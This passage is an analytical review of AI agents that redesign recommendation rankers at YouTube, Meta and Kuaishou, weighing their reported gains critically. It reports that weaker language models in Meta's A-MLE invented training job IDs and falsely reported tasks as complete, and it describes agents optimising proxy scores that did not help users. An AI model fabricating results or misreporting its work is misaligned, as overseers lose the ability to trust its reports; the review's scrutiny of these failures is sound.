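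### Speed and the comparison with engineers

Wang and colleagues estimate that engineers run one to ten experiments a week by hand, and that the agents run about a hundred. They estimate the engineering time per experiment at zero for the agents and one to ten hours a week for people. The true figure for the agents must be above zero, because engineers still review results and somebody has to maintain the system. A company that copied it would also need computers to train the candidates and enough users for live tests.

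Wang and colleagues report that the agents' changes outperformed established human-designed baselines. But the table covers only a handful of the many changes the agents tried, so it gives no success rate. An engineer who launches one of five ideas has a higher success rate than a system that launches six of five hundred, even if the system's six are better on average.

Running so many experiments also makes lucky results more common. If a hundred changes have no effect, two or three will still show a significant gain by chance at the usual 95% threshold. Reviewers will see these at the top of the list, with measured gains that overstate the real ones. The usual remedy is to test the apparent winners again before launch, which takes more traffic and time.

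### Which parts of the design matter

Wang and colleagues gave the optimiser task to seven versions of the system to find out what the agents' performance depends on. The standard version had Gemini 2.5 Pro, the prompt's description of an expert, and the full journal sorted by loss. One version used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another omitted the description of an expert. The other four changed the journal: one sorted past results by date, one included only the best result, one included only the best five, and one included no history. Each version made six separate runs of 70 ideas, for a total of 2,940.

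Wang and colleagues converted the losses to z-scores, which measure distance from the average in standard deviations. A negative score means a better loss than average. The standard version did best, and they conclude that the larger model, the expert description and the full sorted history all help.

With only six runs, however, the intervals are wide, and the order of the weaker versions could easily change in a repeat. Comparing two models also isn't enough to explain why the larger one did better. Wang and colleagues credit its size and greater capacity for reasoning, but Pro and Flash may differ in other ways. The experiment measured offline loss on a single task, so it doesn't show whether a better language model would find better rewards, because the system doesn't judge rewards by loss.

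The finding about the journal fits with what the engineers saw in daily use. When the journal was empty, the agent proposed general textbook improvements. Its ideas became markedly better after a warm-up period, once it had a record of what had worked and failed on this ranker.

### What people still do

Wang and colleagues write that engineers now only present the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. Having engineers present the idea does not fit well with the rest of the paper, in which the agents form their own hypotheses. Wang and colleagues probably mean that a person chooses the problem, such as finding a better reward for the watch page, and the agents work out the specific changes.

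People also decide what counts as an improvement, through the prompt template, which lists the live metrics in order of importance and gives an example of a good proposal. The paper describes no way for the agents to question these entries. Wang and colleagues expect engineers to spend more time on such decisions in future, including those about guardrails and ethical constraints.

The example prompt for the online agent includes a guardrail as a written instruction, telling the agent to keep an unnamed third metric from rising by more than 1%. In Facebook's Bayesian optimisation, by contrast, the limit was part of the calculation. A language model will usually follow a plain instruction, but it may overlook one in a long prompt or misjudge which candidates are likely to stay within the limit.

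Monitoring in the live phase is a second safeguard. The agent "can abort" a test when a metric crosses a threshold, but Wang and colleagues do not explain whether ordinary code forces it to stop or the language model decides. The difference matters most when the agent's own judgement is at fault, which is the case a guardrail exists for.

A limit on each experiment may also be too loose for a system that runs so many. Suppose each test compares a new version only with the previous one, and a metric that should stay low rises by 0.9% with each of ten launches. Every launch stays within the 1% limit, but the metric ends up about 9.4% higher than it started. Engineers working by hand can make the same mistake, though more slowly. A permanent comparison group that keeps the old ranker would reveal the total increase.

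### What outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues don't name the metrics in their table, so readers can't tell how much of each reported gain reflects user satisfaction. They refer to long-term user satisfaction throughout, but their only example of a north star metric is watch time, which can increase without users being more satisfied. For example, someone who stays up too late watching videos adds to watch time even if they regret it the next day.

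The paper also includes no measure of harm to users. For example, it doesn't report whether the new reward changed how often people saw misleading videos, or whether the effects differed for teenagers. YouTube may well check such things before a launch, but the published results don't show whether it did or what it found.

Nobody outside Google has replicated the work, and doing so would probably require YouTube's logs and users. The closest thing to an independent check is *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at two universities, in China and Singapore. In it, agents tried to improve six published recommendation models. Each agent had one graphics processor, twelve hours and no internet access, and the researchers scored the results on data whose labels the agents never saw. They tested seven combinations of a language model (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5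 or DeepSeek V4 Flash) and a harness, which is the set of instructions and tools around the model.

The agents beat the original model in 35 of 42 combinations of task and agent, with an average improvement of 16.1%. This figure is not comparable with the much smaller improvements at YouTube, because the benchmark measures prediction on fixed datasets instead of the behaviour of live users. Most of the improvement also came from newer kinds of recommender whose published settings left plenty of room for tuning. On models that predict clicks, an older and better-studied problem, the average improvement was 3.1%. On a task that combined search with recommendation, five of the seven agents made the model worse.

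Tian and colleagues then sorted the agents' experiments by type. Most of the gains came from tuning hyperparameters, changing the training method and averaging the predictions of several models. New algorithms were rare. By this classification, YouTube's switch to RMSprop and faster training would count as engineering, and the gated path and new reward as changes to the algorithm. YouTube's agents therefore seem to have gone further beyond engineering than most of those in the benchmark. But they had a long journal of past experiments and a prompt instructing them to innovate, and the published results are the successes. Another weakness of the comparison is that a language model sorted the benchmark's experiments.

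In another experiment, Tian and colleagues gave the agents ideas from recent research or human experts. These agents did 13.35% better than agents that relied on their own ideas. The agents could evidently write and test the code for a good idea, but lacked good ideas of their own. If the same holds at YouTube, the engineer who provides the initial research idea contributes more to the result than one would guess from the hours saved.

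## Meta: agents that redesign search and advertising rankers

When a person taps a search bar, an app can suggest searches before they type anything. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes how agents at Meta redesigned Nullstate, the ranker that chooses these suggestions on an unnamed search platform. The paper gives details that Google left out of its account of YouTube, such as how many changes the agents tried and how much computing they used. Meta's agents had less freedom than YouTube's, because they never tested anything on users. They worked offline for a month, and then engineers reviewed the resulting ranker and ran an A/B test.

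### How one round works

The agents run on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. Each round has six steps. In the first, software assembles a prompt from the ranker's current configuration, recent successes and failures, any directions from engineers, and a list headed "What Didn't Work". The list records each rejected idea and how much worse it made the ranker. For example, changing one optimiser setting raised the error by 6.2%.

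In the second step, Claude forms hypotheses. It searches Meta's code and outside research for ideas in one call, picks seven changes to try in another, and then writes the code in seven more calls that run in parallel. Each candidate contains one coherent change, so that engineers can trace a good or bad result to its cause.

In the fourth step, each candidate trains on 64 graphics processors (GPUs). The median run took about three and a half hours from submission to result. An eighth run, the variance probe, trains alongside the seven candidates to show how much the score changes by chance, so it is presumably the current model retrained without changes. Software then scores every run on the same held-out data. In the last step, the agent accepts a candidate if it beats the probe from the same round by at least 0.0005. Rejected ideas go on the list of failures.

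The agent trains seven candidates at once, so it gets seven results in the time one run takes. An engineer can add ideas or warnings to the files the agent reads without stopping the current round, and the additions take effect in the next one.

### Normalised entropy

The score is based on normalised entropy, a measure of how well a model predicts events such as clicks. For one suggestion, the model predicts a click probability p. The penalty, known as log loss, is −ln(p) if the user clicks and −ln(1 − p) if not, so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. Normalised entropy compares the average penalty with that of a model that knows only the overall click rate:

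normalised entropy = (average log loss of the model) / (average log loss of always predicting the overall rate)

In an invented example, users click on 10% of suggestions. Predicting 10% every time gives an average log loss of 0.325. A better model predicts a 40% chance of a click for a fifth of the suggestions and 2.5% for the rest. If both rates are accurate, its average log loss is 0.228, and its normalised entropy is 0.228 / 0.325, or about 0.70.

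The division matters because clicks can be rare. If users click on one suggestion in a thousand, a model that always predicts 0.1% has an average log loss of only 0.008, even though it can't tell one suggestion from another. The closer the click rate is to zero or one, the easier it is to get a low log loss, which is the reason *Efficient Retrieval Scaling with Hierarchical Indexing for Large Scale Recommendation* (2026) gives for the measure.

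A perfect model scores 0, and a model no better than the overall rate scores 1. *Kunlun* (2026) explains that the measure also penalises a model whose predictions are all too high or too low, even if it ranks the items correctly. This is useful in advertising, where an auction uses the probabilities directly. *Memento* (2026) applies the same measure to Meta's advertisements and credits it to work published in 2014.

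For the search ranker, Li and colleagues combined two of these scores:

score = 0.3 × (entropy for clicks) + 0.7 × (entropy for downstream engagement)

Downstream engagement means what people do after they click, such as engaging with the content. The engineers gave it more weight than clicks because, in earlier experiments, better predictions of it had correlated more strongly with better results among users than better predictions of clicks had. If a change lowers the entropy for clicks by 0.0020 but raises the entropy for downstream engagement by 0.0010, the first effect improves the score by 0.0006 and the second worsens it by 0.0007, so the agent rejects the change.

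### A month of search

The main campaign lasted 31 days and 131 rounds. The agent tried 1,097 candidates and accepted 325, or 29.6%. The score fell about 3.4%, from 0.6611 to 0.6388. Predictions of clicks and of downstream engagement both improved, but most of the gain came from downstream engagement, which carried more weight.

A gain of this size is large for a ranker at Meta. *SlimPer* (2026), which tests new models for Instagram, treats an improvement of about 0.03% in normalised entropy as significant. The search ranker may have had more room to improve than Instagram's. Some of the 325 accepted changes could also be noise, because the threshold of 0.0005 was only the average difference that engineers had seen between variance probes. Li and colleagues treat the acceptances as decisions made during a search rather than proven improvements.

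The campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 480 GPUs running continuously for the month. Another 2,798 attempts failed or had to start again, mostly because of temporary faults in Meta's computing systems, but they took only about a tenth of the total job time.

The table shows some of the changes that contributed most to the final score. Each figure is the effect of adding one change to those already in place. The figures don't add up to the total, because some changes that the agent kept made the score worse.

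| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Less label smoothing for downstream engagement | −0.0041 |
| No label smoothing for downstream engagement, and a higher weight on its errors in training | −0.0038 |
| A learned gate on the output of the attention layers | −0.0024 |
| A deeper network in the part of the ranker that learns from another model | −0.0021 |
| Three attention blocks instead of four, each with a wider internal layer | −0.0020 |
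| A higher weight on click errors in training, with more random dropout | −0.0017 |
| Random Fourier features in place of squared features | −0.0013 |

The two largest gains came from settings that an ordinary tuning program could have changed. Label smoothing replaces a firm training label with a softer one, and here it seems to have changed the label for a suggestion with no downstream engagement from 0 to 0.02. A model that learned this perfectly would predict p + 0.02 × (1 − p) when the true probability was p, which makes every prediction slightly too high. Removing the smoothing would then improve normalised entropy without changing how that prediction ranks the suggestions. Some of the offline gain may therefore have made no difference to users, unless removing the smoothing changed how the prediction combined with others.

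The gate and the random Fourier features change the ranker's structure. Li and colleagues report that their team had tried neither before, but both ideas came from outside research, and random Fourier features date from 2007. As with YouTube's switch to RMSprop, the agent found a known method and applied it to a ranker where nobody had used it.

### The test on users

Engineers compared the final ranker with the existing one in an A/B test that lasted just over a week. Search volume rose by 0.23% (95% confidence interval, 0.08% to 0.38%). The gain is statistically significant, but it could be only about a third as large as estimated. Li and colleagues report that the new ranker also beat a refreshed model, which makes it less likely that the gain came only from training on newer data.

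The result for downstream engagement is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues write that both of their main metrics improved significantly, but they give a figure only for search volume and call downstream engagement "directionally positive". Researchers usually use that phrase for a change in the desired direction that isn't statistically significant. The agent worked for a month on a score that gave downstream engagement 70% of the weight, so the missing figure would best show whether the score worked. Search volume is also an ambiguous measure of success, because people may search more if the suggestions are useful or if the suggestions distract them from what they meant to do.

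The test compared only the finished ranker with the old one, so it can't show which of the accepted changes helped users. A few might account for the whole gain, and others might have reduced it.

The new ranker also increased the time to render on screen, which was one of the guardrail metrics. Li and colleagues don't say by how much. The company accepted the delay in return for the extra searches. The agent's score did not include speed, so adding a slow component for a tiny improvement in prediction would have counted as a success. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a pure quality objective does not flag such trade-offs. A limit on render time inside the loop, like the limits in Facebook's Bayesian optimisation, would have let the agent reject slow candidates before they reached users.

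### Why the first version failed

Before this campaign, Li and colleagues had built a simpler version of the agent that tried one change at a time. It kept 10 of the 64 changes it tried on the Nullstate ranker and 5 of 43 on Typeahead, the ranker that completes a search as the user types. Offline scores rose for both rankers, but the gains did not reliably carry over to users.

The problem was the score, the area under the precision–recall curve, which measured only how well the ranker predicted clicks. Precision is the share of the items a model picks that users click on, and recall is the share of all clicked items that it picks. The area summarises the balance between the two as the model picks more items.

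A ranker can do well on this measure by predicting easy clicks. If someone opens the search bar every morning to visit the same friend's profile, the ranker can predict that click with near certainty and scores well for doing so. But the person would have gone to the profile anyway, so a better prediction doesn't improve their experience. Li and colleagues found that such clicks, which they call direct navigation, dominated the score. An agent could keep improving the score without helping anyone find something new.

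The engineers, not the agent, made this diagnosis. They then designed the weighted score and calculated it on a subset of searches that leaned towards keywords, where the ranker had more to contribute. The agent could not have reached the same conclusion from anything in its loop, because it never received results from users and treated a higher score as a better ranker.

Engineers corrected other faults too. The first version put its whole history of experiments into the prompt, and 33.8% of its edits were malformed. A shorter, structured prompt with strict rules about output reduced this to 0.8%, but YouTube's agents did better with their full history than with a shortened one. The first version also tried eight changes to the optimiser in a row, all of which failed, and stopped only when an engineer told it to work on the ranker's structure instead. At YouTube, changing the optimiser had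 produced one of the best results, so which parts are worth changing depends on what engineers have already tuned.

The share of accepted changes on Nullstate rose from 15.6% in the first version to 29.6% in the second. Li and colleagues caution that this is not a controlled comparison, since the score and the amount of searching both changed. An agent will accept more changes if its new score has more room for improvement, even if its ideas are no better.

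The second version had some of the same weaknesses. The list of failed ideas made the agent less likely to get stuck on one type of change but didn't prevent it. The agent sometimes reversed its bad decisions, but not consistently. In one case, it removed a component after 18 later experiments showed it was harmful. The agent found its best ranker well before the campaign ended. Li and colleagues conclude that more computing on the same set of ideas doesn't help, and that further progress needs new kinds of ideas or new rankers to work on.

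In a checklist at the end of the paper, they state that they did not fully measure the uncertainty in their offline results. They also did not properly discuss the risks of a badly chosen reward, unsafe changes to the model, or different effects on different groups of users.

### The Ranking Engineer Agent

Meta has given agents similar work in advertising, where it runs many more rankers. In March 2026, Meta introduced the Ranking Engineer Agent on its engineering blog. The agent plans and runs experiments on the models that rank advertisements, then interprets the results.

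Training can last for days, longer than an ordinary session with a language model. The agent therefore starts a training job and shuts down. Another program waits for the job to finish, then restarts the agent, which continues from its saved notes. If a job fails, the agent uses a guide to common faults to decide whether to retry, repair the code or drop the experiment.

The agent has two components, a planner and an executor. An engineer works with the planner to choose hypotheses, which come from a database of past experiments and from a research agent that studies the current model. The planner estimates how much compute the plan needs, and the engineer approves that amount. The executor then runs the plan. It usually tests the ideas separately first, then combines the promising ones, and then uses the rest of the approved compute on the best combinations. It records every result in the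 database for later plans to use.

Meta's main claim is that the agent achieved "2x model accuracy" across six models, but the company doesn't say which metric it used. The claim is hard to take literally. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, it can't double once it is above 50%, and a model that always predicts "no click" would already be right about most advertisements. If Meta means that normalised entropy halved, the change would be more than a thousand times the 0.03% that counts as significant on Instagram. The post also compares the result with "baseline approaches", which suggests that the agent's improvements may have been twice as large, on average, as those from earlier methods. That would be believable, but Meta doesn't give the size of either improvement, so nobody outside the company can check it.

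Meta's claim about productivity is clearer. It reports that three engineers used the agent to propose improvements for eight models, work that once took two engineers per model. Without the agent, the same work would have taken sixteen engineers, so the gain is roughly the fivefold one that Meta claims. But this figure is based on proposals rather than launches, and engineers can write more proposals without finding more improvements that help advertisers or users.

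### A-MLE and its missing numbers

*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* gives a more technical account of the same kind of work. Nineteen of the 29 people credited in Meta's post about the Ranking Engineer Agent also co-wrote this paper. Both systems draw on past experiments, wait for training jobs and combine changes to structure with changes that save computing, so they may be versions of one system. Because largely the same people produced both accounts, agreement between them is weak evidence.

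A-MLE specializes in transferring ideas from one ranker to another. If a new way of representing users improves a model that predicts clicks, the agent records the result in a shared library, with notes on the type of model it suits. When it later works on a model that predicts purchases, it checks the library for methods that have worked on similar models. Meta's researchers found this transfer to be the agent's greatest strength. It did worse on rankers that engineers had recently changed, because its ideas suited the old versions.

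The agent proposes methods, and a separate language model call judges whether they are new and feasible. After agreeing on a plan with an engineer, the agent edits a separate copy of the code, runs basic checks and a short trial, and starts the full training. It compares each result with the latest production model instead of a fixed baseline. Engineers may improve the production model while the agent is working, so a candidate that beat the old version might not beat the new one. If results vary too much, the system trains the candidate again. An engineer can stop or change the work at the end of each stage.

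The published gains come from one small experimental model that predicts a number rather than a click. Making the model larger reduced its error by 0.44%, several rounds of structural changes reduced it by 0.58%, and a search that also looked for savings in training reduced it by 2.56%. These are relative reductions, and the researchers don't give the error before or after, so a reader can't tell whether 2.56% is a large improvement for this model. They also don't report an A/B test, so the gains are in predictions on stored data, and the effect on advertisers and users is unknown.

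The comparisons with engineers are vaguer still. The agent completed "multiple times" as many experiments per engineer-week, the success rate of its training runs "meaningfully" surpassed the baseline, and its proposals passed review at a "much higher" rate. The paper gives no numbers for these comparisons, perhaps for commercial reasons, so readers can't tell how much better the agent was than the engineers it worked with.

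The paper is more informative about what went wrong. Five kinds of failure kept coming back:

- The agent called functions that sounded plausible but did not exist. Checks caught these before full training, at some cost in computing.
- An improvement disappeared because engineers had updated the production model in the meantime.
- The agent mistook a temporary computer fault for a failure of the idea, and abandoned candidates that might have worked.
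- It promoted a candidate after a single training run, when the results varied enough to need another.
- Weaker language models invented the identification numbers of training jobs and reported tasks as complete when they were not.

A false report of a finished task is the most worrying of these in an automated loop. A bad idea usually produces a bad score, which the system can detect. But if the agent invents the score, every later decision that relies on it is also wrong, unless separate software confirms that the job ran. Li and colleagues' search system uses two independent signals to check that each job has finished.

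### How much depends on the language model

The A-MLE paper compares language models from the Claude Sonnet, Gemini and GPT families on two kinds of work, using the same harness and prompts for every model. In the first, the agent had to follow a set procedure, such as retraining a model, waiting for the result and reporting it. In the second, it had to find the best improvement it could.

On the set procedures, Sonnet 3.5 and later versions, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 completed over 90% of the work on average. The other models couldn't operate the system at all, and often invented job numbers or didn't wait for training to finish.

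The open search gave less consistent results. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 tried bolder changes than the Sonnet models. With a prompt that pressured the model to compete, Sonnet 4.0 found the largest improvement of any model, but GPT-5 became more cautious and lost most of the gains it had made with the ordinary prompt. The researchers do not report how often they repeated each test, so some of these differences could be chance. The newest models they name date from 2025, and later ones may react differently. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who swaps the language model in a working system, because a prompt that makes one model more inventive may make another more cautious.

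In another test, the researchers asked factual and practical questions about running experiments on Meta's systems. A language model without special tools answered 8% correctly, and an agent with general machine-learning tools answered 16%. A-MLE, which also had information about the advertising models, answered 68%. This shows that a capable language model needs the right tools and information, although a model without access to Meta's systems would be expected to do poorly on questions about them.

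From these results, the researchers conclude that the harness matters more than the language model's ability to reason. Their comparison supports only part of that conclusion. Some language models failed completely in the same harness in which others succeeded, so a good harness can't replace a capable model. Among models that can operate the system, the harness may well matter more. Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about search, but they acknowledge that they tried only one language model. Their experience shows that a better score and a better prompt can help, but not how much a different model would have added.

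### KernelEvolve: faster code for the same rankers

A third system, KernelEvolve, makes rankers more efficient without changing what they are meant to predict. It writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a particular chip. Meta uses chips from NVIDIA and AMD as well as its own, and each needs different code. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), the company has more than 1,500 ranking models for advertising, and an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise kernels for each type of hardware.

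KernelEvolve treats this as a search. A language model writes a kernel, software tests it, and the results guide the next attempt. Every attempt is a point on a branching tree. The system can develop the fastest kernel so far, combine ideas from several branches, or start again if progress stops. It gives each kernel the score

score = (time taken by the standard version) / (time taken by the new kernel)

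A kernel that runs in half the time scores 2, and one that crashes or gives a wrong answer scores 0. This test is more reliable than the search agent's because a kernel's output can be checked against a reference answer, while no reference answer exists for the best list of suggestions to show someone.

KernelEvolve's language models include Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and two of Meta's own. The outside models had not been trained to program Meta's chips, because the manuals are private, so the system looks up the relevant pages and adds them to the prompt.

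The kernels in Meta's examples ran between 1.25 and 17 times as fast as the standard versions. On a public benchmark of 250 problems, every kernel passed. A whole model speeds up by less than its kernel does, because the kernel does only part of the work. If one calculation takes a tenth of the running time and becomes 17 times faster, the whole model becomes only about 10% faster. A speed-up can also look large because the standard version is slow. For example, one kernel shortens users' histories, which the old code did separately for each type of data. The new kernel was 9.8 times as fast with nine types. With a single type, it was about half as fast in one test, taking 0.313 milliseconds compared with 0.148 for the old code, although the paper lists its speed-up as 1.0. In production, the kernel doubled the speed of the whole process.

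Results for complete models are more useful. In April 2026, Meta reported that KernelEvolve let an advertising model called Andromeda handle over 60% more requests on NVIDIA chips than already highly optimised code did. On Meta's own chips, another advertising model trained over 25% faster. As at YouTube, faster training also lets agents try more candidates.

KernelEvolve also learns from its own work. It turns successful methods into short written guides and adds them to its library, so that later searches can start from them. Meta also reports that it uses records of past searches to train smaller language models, with the measured speed of the kernels as the reward. The company describes a cycle in which better models write better kernels and so produce better training data, but it gives no figures for how much the models have improved or how many times the cycle has run. The July 2026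 version of the research paper lists similar training for Meta's chips as future work, so the cycle may still be at an early stage.

### Zuckerberg's claim about systems that improve themselves

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a broader claim before any of these accounts appeared. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta memo of 30 July 2025, he wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". He gave no example, and neither did The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*, which reported the statement as a possible turning point.

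Zuckerberg repeated the claim to investors the same day. In a more specific answer to an analyst, recorded in the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said teams had adapted Llama 4, Meta's language model, to build "autonomous AI agents that can help improve the Facebook algorithm". He called this "fairly profound", but said it was happening "in low volume" and that he wasn't sure it had contributed much to the quarter's earnings.

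Zuckerberg also announced that better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Instagram by 6% that quarter, but he did not attribute these gains to the agents. Later in the call, he said that many hundreds or thousands of people could work productively on Meta's feeds and advertising systems.

He also described self-improvement as a research subject. In his view, a system can't become more intelligent than people by learning only from them, so it will need some way to improve itself. That is a much larger ambition than using agents to adjust a feed.

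The accounts from 2025 and 2026 make the remark about the Facebook algorithm more plausible, since agents at Meta have now measurably improved a live ranker. But none of them gives results for the Llama 4 agents that Zuckerberg mentioned. In the search campaign, the best documented case, Claude improved a ranker that Meta had built, and Claude itself did not change. KernelEvolve's training cycle is closer to what the memo describes. Meta presents it as an early step towards its vision of a Ranking Engineer Agent that can "continuously optimize its own performance-critical infrastructure".

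## Kuaishou: a system that also revises its own agents

Engineers rewrote the Meta search agent's prompt by hand when a third of its edits came out malformed. At Kuaishou, a Chinese company best known for its short-video app, software does some of this rewriting. *AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents propose, build and test changes to the company's recommender, and another layer edits the agents' instructions. All the results come from Kuaishou itself.

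### From a loose goal to a live test

The brainstorm agent starts from a loose goal, such as raising watch time. It lists what it may change, what it must leave alone, which guardrails apply and which questions are still open. It then looks for ideas in records of past experiments, a reference library about Kuaishou's code, analyses of user data, and research papers. It proposes up to five candidates at a time. A separate reviewing agent marks at most two as ready, and a person approves, revises, defers or rejects each one.

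The developing agent turns an approved idea into code. Code that crashes is easy to catch, so Lao and colleagues worry more about code that runs but does the wrong thing. For example, an early version of the agent invented a plausible name for a piece of data about an item, and a ranker using that name would have read the wrong value. The agent now has to look up every name of this kind before using it. It must also put each new feature behind a switch that is off by default, so adding the code doesn't change what users see.

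When the agent proposes a new structure for the neural network, it has to state in advance what the training logs should show if the idea works for the reason given. In one case it added a gate, taken from a research paper, that multiplies a list of numbers x by tanh(Vx), where V is a set of learned weights. AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, rose by 0.0003. But the logs showed that the gate was stuck near zero because V had started out too small, which blocked the input and kept the gate from learning. The system therefore did not record the gain as a success. In the next round the agent changed the gate to x × (1 + tanh(Vx)), which passes x through almost unchanged when V is small, and AUC rose by 0.0022. Ordinary code reads the AUC from the logs, so a language model cannot invent it.

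The evaluation agent runs the A/B test. It picks groups of users who aren't in any other experiment, submits the new settings, checks the daily metrics, and recommends keeping the change, extending the test or discarding the change. A person has to create the test on Kuaishou's platform and approve expanding it beyond the first small release. If a change fails, the agent records the reason so that the brainstorm agent can avoid the same idea.

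### How the system edits an agent's instructions

The harness-evolution layer works on one agent at a time. It can change the agent's instructions, its checks, the format of its output and its rules for using tools. Lao and colleagues call the method semantic-gradient-based prompt optimisation, by analogy with ordinary training. A written diagnosis takes the place of the gradient and shows how to change the prompt, with no calculus involved. One round has five steps:

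1. Software samples a few records of past sessions and draws up scoring criteria from what people asked for. Their later messages are useful because they often reveal a requirement that the agent had missed.
2. An evaluator, which is also a language-model agent, compares the records with the current instructions and describes what went wrong, such as a missing requirement or steps in the wrong order.
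3. Another agent turns this diagnosis into a limited edit.
4. A language model rewrites the original requests as self-contained tasks. AgentX runs every task twice, once with the old instructions and once with the new ones.
5. The evaluator scores both sets of results by the same criteria. The system admits the edit if it scores higher by more than a set margin and leaves the data formats, tool limits and human reviews intact. Otherwise the old instructions stay, and the system stores the rejected edit with an explanation of the failure.

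The language model, the tools, the overall coordination and the other agents stay fixed during a run. This makes it easier to attribute a change in score to the edit, although chance can still play a part. Lao and colleagues write in their conclusion that the layer also updates the underlying language model, but the method they describe does not. They also don't describe revising the evaluator or the editing agent, which affects whether to call the process recursive.

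Kuaishou used this method on the stage that generates ideas. The table shows what each of five rounds added to the instructions, with the replay score.

| Round | What the edit told the agent to do | Replay score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restate the goal, the limits and any missing information before generating ideas | 75.15% |
| 2 | List the evidence for each idea and mark what is unavailable | 77.82% |
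| 3 | Describe every idea in a standard form, including how it should affect the business | 90.67% |
| 4 | Separate new ideas from duplicates and record reasons for rejection | 97.33% |
| 5 | Rank the ideas and give criteria for evaluating each one | 98.00% |

A score of 98% means that a language model gave the written proposals an average of 4.9 out of 5, not that 98% of the ideas worked. Several of the edits also told the agent to produce documents that are easy to mark against a list of criteria, so some of the rise may reflect better presentation.

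The scores from different rounds aren't strictly comparable either, because the system drew up new tasks and criteria each time. Comparisons within a round are sounder, because the old and new instructions are tested on the same tasks. In other runs, which used ten replay tasks per round, some scores rose steadily while others levelled off early, dropped for a while or fluctuated. Lao and colleagues therefore describe the method as a search with a gate, rather than as steady improvement. They don't report a more direct test, which would give the old and new instructions equal numbers of live experiments and count how many changes from each were worth releasing.

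The version for the developing agent scores against a firmer standard, code changes that Kuaishou's engineers wrote and approved in the past. The agent receives only the requirements for each change, and the evaluator then compares the agent's code with the engineers' code. The largest part of the score, 40%, depends on whether the two do the same thing. On one complicated module, the score rose from 2.60 to 4.90 out of 5 as the instructions accumulated lessons from earlier failures. In another case, it fell from 3.67 to 1.80 after the evaluator misdiagnosed a failure and proposed an edit that conflicted with an existing rule. The replay step exists to reject such edits. Even when it works, this method mostly teaches the agent to write code as Kuaishou's engineers already do.

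### Three weeks on the Kuaishou app

Lao and colleagues ran three copies of the system, which they call workers, for three weeks on Kuaishou's main feed and its local-services business. The workers produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review. Of those, 100 reached an A/B test, and 10 of the tested changes did well enough to qualify for release to all users. This 10% success rate is at the low end of what Kohavi and colleagues found for search engines.

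Eight of the ten changes were for the main feed and increased time spent on the app by a "cumulative" 0.561%. The other two brought local services more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue. The word "cumulative" suggests that Lao and colleagues added up gains from separate tests. Such a sum can overstate the joint effect if two changes account for the same extra minutes, or if some of the gains were due to chance. They report no confidence intervals and no test of all eight changes together against the old feed, which would measure the joint effect directly. Three weeks is also too short to detect a slow reversal like the one in Facebook's clickbait experiment.

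Lao and colleagues attribute 91.4% of the 268 rejections to practical limits and only 8.7% to errors by the agents. In 64.7% of cases, another experiment was already using the setting that the rejected idea would have changed. In another 14.5%, the idea needed data about users or items that the live system didn't have.

That split makes the agents look better than they are. Each idea gets only one reason, and a conflict over settings takes priority over a weak hypothesis, so a poor idea for a setting already in use counts as a conflict. Repeats of past experiments also count as a limit of the platform, although the brainstorm agent has records of those experiments so that it can avoid repeating them.

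The next table compares one worker with one engineer using Kuaishou's ordinary manual process.

| Per week | AgentX worker | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
| Changes fit for release | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Gain in app time | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |
| Share of ideas fit for release | 2.7% | 5.1% |

An engineer's idea is almost twice as likely to succeed as a worker's, which Lao and colleagues attribute to engineers choosing their ideas carefully beforehand. The worker makes up for this by trying many more ideas. In the table, a worker produces almost 14 times as many successful changes as an engineer but only 3.7 times the gain in app time, so an engineer's average successful change adds more app time. Lao and colleagues don't discuss this difference. Even without the two local-services changes, an engineer's successful change adds an average of about 0.21% to app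 time, and a worker's about 0.07%.

Lao and colleagues call the 3.7-fold gain an increase per unit of human capacity, but they don't report how many hours people spent reviewing ideas and setting up tests for each worker. They also don't say how many engineers the comparison covers, or over what period.

### The claim of weekly doubling

Lao and colleagues report that each worker's throughput roughly doubled every week through "self-evolution". Between the first and third weeks, the number of experiments running at once rose from 15 to 60, the share of ideas passing review from 15% to 45%, and the number of changes fit for release from two a week to five.

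The rise from 15 to 60 running experiments is only two doublings, which is weak evidence of a trend. Changes fit for release grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.5, so their ratio to running experiments fell from about 13% to 8%. With so few successes, the fall could be due to chance or to unfinished tests.

The paper attributes the growth to accumulated skills, records of past mistakes, and better templates for trial runs of new code. These probably helped, but a new system usually speeds up in its first weeks anyway, as engineers fix faults and learn to use it. Running another worker for the same three weeks with its instructions and records frozen would have shown how much the accumulated material contributed.

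Doubling also can't go on for long, since ten more weeks of it would mean over 61,000 experiments running at once. Lao and colleagues confine the doubling to an early phase, but they still expect throughput to rise almost in proportion to the number of workers, because "no stage forces ideas to contend for a shared resource". Their own figures contradict this, since competition for settings caused nearly two-thirds of the rejections.

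### Rewarding what people do after a video

The most detailed example concerns post-consumption value, a score for what people do after watching a video, such as sharing, saving or replaying it. Kuaishou wanted to raise watch time without disturbing other metrics. The brainstorm agent proposed five ideas, including stronger protection for users who react badly to recommendations, and chose to boost videos with high post-consumption value. The developing agent wrote the formula

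S₁ = B × (1 + βP)

where B is an existing score based on relevance, P is the post-consumption value and β sets how much it counts. With an invented β of 0.1, a video with P = 0.5 would score 5% higher than before.

The first test had weak results. Watch time per person rose by 0.034%, and a separate metric Kuaishou calls "user watch time" rose by 0.021%, but neither gain was statistically significant. The number of active devices fell by 0.023%, and average use among people aged 18 to 30 fell by 0.032%. Measures of variety, such as the number of interests a person's feed covered, also fell. The evaluation agent concluded that the formula was rewarding bait, because people also share and replay poor videos designed to provoke them.

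For the second test, the agents changed three things at once:

S₂ = D × (1 + β(u) × max(P − τ, 0))

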